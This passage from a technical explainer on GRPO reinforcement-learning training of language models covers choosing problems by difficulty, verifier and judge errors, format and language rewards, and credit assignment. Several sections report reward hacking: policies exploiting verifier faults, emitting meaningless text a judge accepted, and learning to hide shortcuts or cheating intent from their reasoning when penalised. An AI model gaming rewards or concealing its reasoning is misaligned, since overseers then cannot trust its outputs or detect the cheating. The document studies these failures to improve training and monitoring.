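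Predicting each problem's success rate before sampling avoids most of the waste. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) bases this prediction on the problem's earlier results and looks for problems near a target rate. With Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a target of 50% worked better than 30% or 70%. The formula for the pull can explain little of this, since the factor is 0.46 at both 30% and 70% and 0.50 at 50%. Prediction errors had a larger effect. With a target of 70%, the batches filled with problems the model always solved, and with a target of 30%, they contained too many it never solved.

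Estimates based on past results are of little use when a collection is so large that the model rarely sees a problem twice. *Goldilocks RL* instead trains a second, smaller language model, the selector, to predict from a problem's text how much its scores will vary. The selector picks the problem with the highest predicted standard deviation from eight random candidates, but 20% of the picks are random so that it also trains on problems for which its predictions are too low. After each group of answers is scored, the actual standard deviation becomes a training example for the selector.

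Mahrooghi and colleagues tested this on OpenMathReasoning, which has more than 3 million problems, with groups of 16. To keep the comparison fair, they gave each method eight GPUs in total, including the one that ran the selector. The last column shows how many fewer steps the method needed to match GRPO's final accuracy.

| Model | GRPO | With selector | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
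| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% |

Four repeated runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same gap. On Polaris, a collection of about 50,000 problems, the selector again beat plain GRPO for every model. But with Qwen2.5-7B, the method that tracks each prompt's earlier results scored higher than the selector, at 38.9% against 36.0%, probably because the same problems came up more often.

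This is the best evidence here that choosing problems of medium difficulty saves computation. But Mahrooghi and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The method also steers training away from problems the model never solves.

### Easier problems first

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that easy examples can make hard ones learnable, but results are mixed on whether the easy ones should come first. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on logic puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five scored 44.8%, compared with 41.2% after training on the same puzzles in random order and 31.0% without training. But *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found no consistent benefit from any ordering it tried on two sets of deduction problems, under either GRPO or supervised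 fine-tuning.

The theorem requires the training data to include easy examples, but they don't have to come first. A random mixture contains them from the start, and problems that are still too hard contribute little to GRPO's updates. The order of the problems should therefore matter less than their range of difficulty.

Even a good range of difficulty may not help when the problems have little in common. Qu and colleagues collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, and added 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. With this mix, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than it did with training on the hard problems alone, but it levelled off lower. Adding even easier problems did more harm.

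A smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem suggests why. An unrelated easy problem greatly delayed progress on the hard one, while a closely related easy problem delayed it much less. The researchers call this effect ray interference, in which updates keep improving what already earns rewards at the expense of what doesn't yet. Contest problems have much less in common with each other than Ran-Milo and colleagues' chains did.

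### Larger groups

A larger group is more likely to include a rare success, but it takes proportionally more compute. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 64 has mixed scores 47% of the time. Splitting the same 64 responses into groups of 16 for four different problems would give an average of 0.59 groups with mixed scores. Larger groups therefore make a particular hard problem more likely to contribute to training, but they don't produce more useful groups for the same number of responses.

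For very hard problems, the number of responses needed soon becomes impractical. A 90% chance of at least one success takes about 230 responses at a success rate of 1%, and about 2,300 at 0.1%. Larger groups also did not help in Mahrooghi and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B, where ordinary GRPO reached 40.9% with groups of 8, 41.0% with groups of 16 and 38.4% with groups of 32 after the same number of steps.

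### Partial credit for all-wrong groups

Another option is to score wrong responses by how far they got before the first mistake. *Spectral Policy Optimization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this when every response in a group is wrong. A stronger language model reads each response sentence by sentence, alongside a reference solution, and finds the first real mistake. If a response has five equal steps and the first mistake is in the fourth, its score is 3/5. A curve then converts this score into a reward below 1, so no wrong response can earn as much as a correct one. Responses that fail early all get nearly the same low reward, while rewards for those that fail later differ more.

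The rewards in the group now differ, so GRPO can compute advantages as usual. Responses that reason soundly but hit the length limit also get credit. The researchers applied the method only in the first three passes over the data because they believed problems still unsolved after that were beyond the model.

Averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with partial credit |
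|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9% | 63.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9% | 40.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The gains over GRPO are consistent but small, between 0.7 and 1.7 points, and scores on some benchmarks fell. The comparison also favours partial credit, because the judge draws on a stronger model and written solutions, while GRPO uses only right-or-wrong rewards. In a separate test, Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only on all-wrong groups. Its score on the AMC 2023 contest problems rose from 64.2% to 69.5%, so a model can learn from these groups. However, partial credit makes the reward depend on a judge's assessment, and the policy may learn to exploit that reward.

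### Starting the solution for the model

According to *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025), GRPO can't learn from a problem that the model never solves, even in hundreds of attempts. But whether the model ever solves a problem depends on how many attempts it makes and when it makes them. Chakma and colleagues looked at 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. In a later test with 128 responses per problem, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

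Qu and colleagues tried several ways to find such rare successes. Ordinary training made only about 6% of their hard problems solvable. Adding a bonus for more random sampling, or loosening the clipping, made the model's output increasingly random but didn't help it solve more problems. Rewarding pass@*k* directly also failed, because a problem with a success rate of zero has a pass@*k* of zero.

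Showing the model the beginning of a human solution did work. For each problem, Qu and colleagues chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success. They trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without this hint. The model learned to finish solutions from the hint, and this skill carried over to the problems without hints. It solved 10% more of the hard training problems than a model given standard training, measured by pass@16. On recent contest problems, pass@1 rose from 48% in the starting model to as much as 58%.

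The carry-over depended on the model's existing habits. When the researchers told the model not to repeat or revisit the hint, it solved more problems with hints and fewer without them. They think a model that goes back over the hinted steps also learns to reason from points it could reach by itself.

*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses partial solutions only to generate responses. It then computes the update as if the model had written those responses after seeing only the problem, and corrects for the difference in probability.

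Hints given during training do not always help a model solve new problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in five different ways. The hints changed the model's behaviour during training, but did not measurably improve its results on new problems beyond ordinary reinforcement learning. This was a small run in a different subject. It may also matter that the hints described the set-up rather than giving the start of a solution, which the model could have continued in its own words.

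### When correct answers teach little

Models improve slowly on some problems even though they occasionally solve them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three small models with GRPO and tracked the problems that each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 25.6% of these problems became learnable, 23.5% never earned a reward in at least one of three runs, and 30.2% earned rewards but stayed below a 10% success rate.

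The obvious explanations didn't account for the gap. It remained even when the researchers replayed old successes where necessary, so that every group contained one correct response and seven wrong ones. Removing the KL penalty, loosening the clipping and using groups of 64 didn't close it either.

They found a more likely cause in the correct responses, many of which reached the right answer through bad reasoning. In one, the model had to find the volume of a region in space but confused the region with a square. It multiplied the square's area by an unjustified factor of 1/8 and got the correct volume, 32. Raising the probability of such a response doesn't teach the model anything that works on other problems. The gradients from these problems also had little in common with those from the rest of the data, so progress on other problems didn't help much with these.

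Chakma and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5-0.5B experiment and found that the "unlearnable" problems do improve, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones, so "slow to learn" describes them better. They also showed that part of the difference in gradients was a measurement error, because hard problems have fewer correct responses to average over, which makes their gradients noisier. Easy problems' gradients looked 2.3 times as similar to each other as those of the unlearnable group, but only 1.5 times as similar when the researchers used equal numbers of correct responses.

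Chen, He and Zhao found that extra problems of the same kind barely helped, so more reinforcement learning may not be the best solution. But in two Llama models mid-trained on 20 billion tokens, the gradients of hard problems were more like those of other problems. Mid-training may therefore make more problems useful, though the researchers did not check whether these models learned them faster.

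### Reading the training logs

The average reward alone can hide these failures. If a model always solves half the problems in a batch and never solves the rest, the average is 0.5 but the model learns nothing from the batch. Mahrooghi and colleagues saw a milder form of this with a competing method that aimed for a success rate near 50%. Its average reward stayed closer to 0.5 than their own method's did, but more of its groups had the same score for every answer.

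The logs should therefore give the shares of all-right, all-wrong and mixed groups separately. A program that discards groups with identical scores has to count them first. The typical signs are:

| Problem | Signs in the logs |
|---|---|
| Training problems too hard | Most groups are all wrong, and the average reward stays near zero |
| Training problems too easy | The share of all-right groups keeps growing, while accuracy on new problems levels off |
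| Useful habits missing | Many groups are mixed, but the reward levels off early and responses show little checking or backtracking |
| Model only guessing | Many groups are mixed, but accuracy stays at the level of chance |
| Unsuitable template | The reward starts near zero and jumps within a few updates, and the untrained model does much better with another template |
| Length limit too low | Many wrong responses stop at the limit without an answer |
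| Easy problems crowding out hard ones | The average reward rises, while the share of problems with at least one correct response stalls or falls |

The length limit can also make a rise in reward look like better reasoning when the model is only finishing more of its responses. Yang points out that under a tight limit, the first difference GRPO can reward is whether a response finished at all. Plotting the share of finished responses next to the reward separates the two effects.

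*CurveRL* (2026) tracks the share of training problems with at least one correct response out of eight. In its runs with two Qwen3 base models, this share started at similar levels under plain GRPO and two methods that weight prompts differently. The share under GRPO then fell below the others, and the gap widened during training. A model can thus stop producing correct answers to some hard problems while its average reward is still improving.

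## Writing the reward

Every figure in those logs depends on the verifier, the program that decides which responses are correct. A verifier can reject a correct response (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). GRPO has no other information about correctness, so it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts.

### Matching answers

Most math verifiers use hand-written rules to put the final answer into a standard form and compare it with the answer key. The simplest compare the answers as text, so they may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Better verifiers parse the notation, but they can still reject "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours".

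In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They had several models answer problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to label the correct responses, after checking that its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. Three widely used rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones on average. The share was 22% on one of the harder sets and over 40% on general science questions. The verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

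In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), two language models agreed that 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected were correct. This is compatible with the 14% figure because that is the share of correct answers that were rejected, whereas 38.5% is the share of rejections that were correct. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the verifier rejects 14% of those answers and all 200 wrong ones, then 112 of its 312 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes. The most common causes of mistaken rejections in *TinyV* were words in the answer, formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

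Which answers a verifier accepts can depend heavily on how a team configures it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit that tested four configurations on exact rewrites of the reference answer. The strictest accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. The audit also found a verifier that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

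### What one error does to a group

In the earlier group of eight, two responses correctly give 77 as the sum of the primes below 20. Suppose one of them puts the whole equation, 2 + 3 + … + 19 = 77, in the box, and the script fails to match it. The group then has one success instead of two. The accepted response's advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.65, while the rejected one's falls from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as for the six wrong responses. The update therefore makes the rejected response's sound reasoning less likely.

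The effect of a single error depends on how many of the eight responses are really correct:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Error | Advantage of the misjudged response without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The correct response is rejected | +2.65 | 0 |
| 2 | One correct response is rejected | +1.73 | −0.38 |
| 8 | One correct response is rejected | 0 | −2.65 |
| 2 | One wrong response is accepted | −0.58 | +1.29 |
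| 0 | One wrong response is accepted | 0 | +2.65 |

A false negative does the most direct damage on problems that the model has mastered. When every response in a group is correct, the group should produce no update, but a wrongly rejected response gets the largest penalty possible in a group of eight. On hard problems, a false negative can remove the only success and leave the group with no training signal. Xu and colleagues saw this early in a GRPO run with groups of eight. Their verifier rejected every response for 50% of the prompts, while the language models that rechecked its decisions rejected every response for only 35%. Almost a third of the groups that the verifier marked entirely wrong therefore contained a correct answer.

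If the verifier always rejects a particular answer format, the model can learn to avoid it. This is mostly harmless, but the resulting gain on a benchmark can be mistaken for better mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, the answer extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

### Tests, proofs and judges

Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. When researchers gave HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, 80 times as many tests, pass@*k* fell by as much as 28.9%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, an automated search found an incorrect fix that passed the tests. Gupta and Joshi, who collect these figures, add that having a language model write the tests can replace one error with the other. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests were defective and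 rejected the reference fix.

A proof checker such as Lean comes closest to certainty, but it confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, not that the statement expresses the intended problem. If a mistake in translating the problem makes the statement trivial, the checker will accept a trivial proof. If the mistake makes the statement false, no response can earn the reward.

Language models can judge answers that rules can't match, but they reject more correct answers and accept more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of the correct responses and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. A learned reward model was stricter, accepting only 2.0% of the wrong responses but rejecting 39.2% of the correct ones.

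A judge's error rate also changes with the model it judges. One judge that worked without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a strong one. A team that tests its judge only before training may therefore overestimate how many wrong answers the judge will catch as the model improves.

### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

Suppose first that errors strike at random. If the verifier accepts a share *f*ₚ of wrong responses and rejects a share *f*ₙ of correct ones, a correct response earns 1 − *f*ₙ on average and a wrong one earns *f*ₚ. Training depends on the difference:

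$$\text{gap}=1-f_p-f_n$$

On MATH, the gap is 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the language model. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update shrinks in proportion to the gap but keeps its direction as long as the gap is positive. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that learning slows as the gap narrows, stops when it reaches zero, and reverses when it is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the predicted boundary at zero. They also found that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same gap, which the formula does not account for.

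Some models can learn despite a surprising amount of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a PPO run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for only 30% of the questions.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general conclusion that this kind of training is robust to noise. It argues that many of the supposedly wrong labels in some earlier tests were correct, and that random noise is a poor model of the errors of a rule-based verifier, which makes the same mistake every time. The second objection matters more for GRPO, because a policy can learn from a repeated mistake.

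By the selection argument, any feature that makes the verifier accept a response whether or not its answer is right becomes more common with each update, even if it starts out very rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 has such a feature and always earns the reward, while other responses earn it half the time. Repeated filtering doubles the odds of the feature each round, so after ten rounds most responses have it. This is called reward gaming, or reward hacking, because the policy earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

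Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments in which researchers built such faults into a verifier. One fault, triggered by a single word, reduced final accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because it offered too little advantage over solving the problem. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much its faults will harm training. A fault that affects almost none of the initial responses can ruin a run if the policy finds it, while frequent random errors may only slow training.

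### Combining rules with a judge

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier to recover correct answers that rules reject while avoiding some of a model judge's faults. It applies the rules first, then uses a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck only the rejected responses. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on a mathematics collection with each verifier. The hybrid raised the best average score on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about a quarter. On general science questions, where the rules reject far more correct answers, its lead was 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check.

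The researchers then fine-tuned the small judge. On a fixed test of responses that the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the responses it accepted were correct. But training with the fine-tuned judge went worse. After about 450 iterations, the reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply, because the policy had begun to produce meaningless text that the judge accepted. Even the best checkpoint scored 55.6%, barely above the result with rules alone.

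A verifier that gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning held up much better. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge that reasons in text gives the policy more to manipulate, since misleading words can steer the reasoning before the verdict. They used only one verifier without written reasoning in training, but it also resisted deliberate attacks far better than most of the judges they tried.

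The fixed test did not reveal the collapse. The researchers saw it because they sampled responses to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint and had GPT-4o grade them as well. Any team that trains against a judge can do something similar with a second verifier that is not used in training. A growing gap between its scores and the judge's is a warning sign.

### The format reward

A format reward, such as the one for using the required tags in R1-Zero's training, helps the verifier find the answer. The tags also separate the reasoning from the answer, so later stages can treat them differently.

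In a weak model, it can also drown out the reward for correctness. Suppose that one of eight responses is correct and uses the tags, three are wrong but use the tags, and four are wrong without them. With one point for each reward, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.70, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Accuracy and format rewards | Accuracy reward only |
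|---|---|---|
| Correct, with tags (1) | +1.98 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, with tags (3) | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, without tags (4) | −0.90 | −0.38 |

The update now makes three wrong responses more likely. A model that can already solve many of the problems soon gets past this stage, but one that rarely solves any may spend many updates learning to put tags around a guess. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained a Llama model on word problems, for example, it often put filler between its thinking tags early in the run.

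A strict format rule causes a different problem, false negatives, if it withholds the accuracy reward from correct answers with the wrong layout. Zeng and colleagues trained ten base models for *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) and found that rigid format requirements discouraged exploration in models that were bad at following instructions and lowered their final accuracy.

A separate format reward isn't always necessary. Xu and colleagues trained without one. Their verifier looked for the answer in a box, so a model had to learn to put its answer there to earn any reward. This works if the base model already boxes its answers some of the time.

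### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of reasoning

A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, just as it can exploit a judge's errors. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as its main reason for using only rules to reward reasoning. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also take a lot of computation and complicate training.

DeepSeek used reward models for general requests in the last stage of R1's training, because no rule can score helpfulness. It trained one model on 66,000 pairs of responses to judge helpfulness and another on 106,000 labelled responses to judge safety. DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each helpfulness pair four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear preference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to prefer long ones.

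Even with these precautions, the policy learned to raise its helpfulness reward without improving. *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the reward rose during training while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. To limit this, DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 updates.

DeepSeek was more willing to use a model as a judge outside reinforcement learning. When it collected solutions for fine-tuning, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some of the answers with a reference. The judge's mistakes could add bad examples to the fine-tuning data, but the policy could not adapt to those mistakes over thousands of updates.

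### What an answer-only reward leaves free

A reward based only on the final answer shapes the reasoning only in ways that affect how often that answer is right. Other features of the reasoning are left unconstrained, such as R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which is the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If 90 of 100 words are in that language, the response gets 0.9 on top of its other rewards. To measure the effect, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. Language consistency stayed stable with it, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek used it anyway because people find the result easier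 to read.

Such a reward can have more influence than its size suggests. Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct, but seven score 1.0 for language and one scores 0.9. After division by the standard deviation, the lower-scoring response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only one with a wrong answer. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the difference of 0.1 hardly matters. The language reward therefore has its strongest effect on problems that the model always or never solves.

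DeepSeek addressed other aspects of readability by filtering the fine-tuning data rather than adding a reward. Before the second round of fine-tuning, it removed responses whose reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

### Whether the reasoning reflects what decided the answer

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. An answer-only reward indirectly encourages some faithfulness, because when the model can't solve a problem without intermediate results, it will usually get the answer wrong unless it writes them down. But the model can answer many questions without writing anything down, and then it gets the same reward whether its explanation is true or merely plausible.

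Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints to the answer into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also tracked a model during reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. The rate at which it acknowledged hints rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

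So this kind of training seems to make reasoning somewhat more faithful, but still not reliable. The test is narrow, though. A model can use a hint without mentioning it more easily than it can do a long calculation without writing it out, so the results probably understate how much the written steps matter on hard mathematics.

### Scoring the reasoning itself

A team could try to fix these faults by scoring the reasoning too, but such a score can punish the wrong thing. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

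Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there would have been 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

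This follows from the selection argument. Suppose two responses take the same shortcut and get the same answer, but only one mentions the shortcut. The penalty lowers that response's score, and the update moves the policy toward the other. In a comparable run where the reasoning was removed before scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to leave them out. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar effect in 2025. When they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

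This is the main reason not to score the reasoning. People can read a chain of thought to discover that a policy is gaming its reward, but only as long as training doesn't reward the policy for leaving that out. Google cites the accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

There are also good reasons to score the reasoning. People read the reasoning of models such as R1, so its language and content matter to them. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but its safety model scored the whole response because harmful content could appear in either part. Also, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a correct answer reached by bad steps is a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning.

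Judging the steps, however, brings back the problem of learned rewards. In one GRPO experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model scored the individual steps. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of what it had learned was a style that the scoring model rewarded.

These arguments apply more to some scores than to others. A policy can satisfy the language reward by writing in one language, and hiding how it got the answer earns it nothing extra. A penalty for admitting a shortcut is much riskier, because leaving out the admission is usually easier than solving the problem properly. Penalising the shortcut itself, where it appears in the answer or the code, is safer. The policy may still learn shortcuts that the verifier misses, but it then has less incentive to leave them out of its reasoning, where someone might notice them.

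## Giving credit to individual steps: group scores, process scores and critics

Besides catching bad reasoning, judging the steps can separate the parts of a response that helped from those that did not. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. As *EP-GRPO* (2026) points out, it therefore penalises correct tokens in failed responses and rewards wrong tokens in successful ones. Credit assignment is the task of dividing credit for an outcome among the steps that led to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, ranks GRPO's credit as the coarsest and PPO's as finer but only approximate, because PPO depends on a learned critic.

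### What averaging repairs

GRPO's mistakes about individual steps partly cancel over many responses. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so that each correct response in a large group has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If responses that contain a certain step succeed 60% of the time, the step's average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. A step that makes no difference to success averages zero. GRPO thus credits useful steps on average, but slowly. Because each response contributes either +1 or −1, a step must occur in about 100 responses before an average of +0.2 is two standard errors above zero.

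The same thing happens inside a single group when responses begin alike. In this example, four responses add up the primes below 20. All four start with the same words, and three then list the primes correctly. Two of those three get the correct sum, 77, in different words, while the third adds wrongly and gets 67. The fourth response counts 1 as a prime and gets 78. Two of the four are correct, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the correct responses and −1 for the incorrect ones.

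```
                                    copies  correct  average advantage
The primes below 20 are                4       2          0
├── 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19         3       2         +0.33
│   ├── first addition, 77             1       1         +1
│   ├── second addition, 77            1       1         +1
│   └── faulty addition, 67            1       0         −1
└── 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, ... and 78          1       0         −1
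```

The correct list appears in three responses, with advantages of +1, +1 and −1. The three copies are the same tokens in the same context, so their advantages add up to +1, or an average of +0.33 per copy. The list therefore becomes more likely, even though one of the three responses failed. The faulty addition appears only once and gets the full −1. The opening words appear in every response, so their advantages cancel.

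### The process reward inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that this holds for every such tree. They give each stretch of text a process reward equal to the average outcome reward of the responses that share it. The correct list gets 2/3. Subtracting the group's mean of 1/2 and dividing by its standard deviation of 1/2 gives +0.33, the same number as before. Training on these process rewards produces exactly the same update as training on the outcome rewards.

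The proof uses the fact that when responses share an opening, each token in it has the same probability and KL penalty in every response. Adding up the responses' separate advantages is therefore the same as multiplying their average advantage by the number of responses. Doing this for every stretch of the tree turns one objective into the other.

The result assumes that every token in the group has the same weight. If each response's loss were divided by its length, a shared opening would count for less in a longer response. The result also assumes only one gradient step per batch, so that clipping never takes effect. Many GRPO runs meet both conditions.

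To find out how often responses share openings, Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six had a tree with no branches of this kind, and none of 1,100 groups of 36 did. The shared portion grew during training as the responses became more alike. But a group counts even if only two of its responses share a few words, so these figures don't show how much of the reasoning gets its own credit. Once a response's wording differs from all the others, the rest of it gets only the outcome score. The theorem is also an identity, so it describes what GRPO already computes and adds no information to the rewards.

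Sullivan and Koller use it to argue that multiplying by the number of copies causes a flaw in GRPO. Suppose six responses score 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the best one shares its opening with the two that score 0. The opening's average reward is 0.33, below the group's mean of 0.42, so its advantage is −0.22. The update applies this three times, which makes the start of the best response less likely. When a common opening has a positive advantage, the multiplication raises its probability quickly and leaves the policy less room to try others.

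Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses in the group that share it. In the tree of primes, the total push on the correct list falls from +1 to +0.33, while the push on tokens after the last branch stays the same. They tested it on two small models with groups of six, with and without a KL penalty, and averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

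| Model | KL coefficient | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 | 51.8% | 48.4% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 51.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0 | 8.1% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.04 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.7% |

λ-GRPO also reached a higher validation accuracy in all four runs, on average in less than half as many steps. This is encouraging but thin evidence. The largest gain, 7.4 points, comes from a run in which ordinary GRPO made the model worse, and two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems.

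Whether the multiplication is a flaw is also debatable. A common opening counts for more because the policy writes it more often, and the policy gradient requires that weighting. λ-GRPO is better understood as a deliberate preference for rarer openings. It also doesn't fully solve the problem in the example, since the best response's opening still gets −0.22, though only once.

### Scoring the steps directly

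An explicit process reward doesn't need responses to overlap. It usually comes from a process reward model, which scores each step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines this score as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer.

The DeepSeek team that introduced GRPO tried this in 2024. They normalised the step scores across all the steps in a group, then gave each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5, the tokens of the first step get −0.5, those of the second −1.0 and those of the third −1.5. The two sound steps still get negative advantages, but smaller ones than the mistaken third step. These sums can also reward a response for having more steps, since with ten steps at +0.5 each, the tokens of the first step get +5.

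In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, step scores produced higher accuracy than outcome scores on both GSM8K and MATH. Both kinds of score came from learned reward models, so the experiment does not show that step scores beat a program that checks the answer. The later R1-Zero run did not use step scores.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison in *Save the Good Prefix*, where they train three Qwen3 models on MATH problems using a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The simplest use of step scores, averaging them over a response and mixing the average with the right-or-wrong reward, did worse than plain GRPO on all three models. The partial-credit method of Chen, Li and colleagues, which scores a wrong response by how far it got before its first mistake, did worse on the two base models and about the same on the instruction-tuned one. Both methods reduce the step scores to one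 number per response, so every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong responses from training and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first mistake came 34% of the way through the steps. To credit these correct steps, their method gives a correct response a score of 1, the steps before the first mistake in a wrong response 0.5, and everything from the first mistake onward 0. It then subtracts the group's average but skips the division by the standard deviation.

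Suppose one of four responses is correct, and each wrong response has a sound opening that makes up 40% of its tokens. Those tokens score 0.5 and the rest score 0, so each wrong response averages 0.2 and the group averages 0.4. The correct response gets +0.6, the sound openings +0.1, and the rest of each wrong response −0.4. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would give +0.75 to the correct response and −0.25 to every token of the others, including the sound openings. Unlike GRPO, the method also produces an update from the rewards when all the responses are wrong.

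The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Averaged step scores | Partial credit | Credit for the sound opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 37.1% | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

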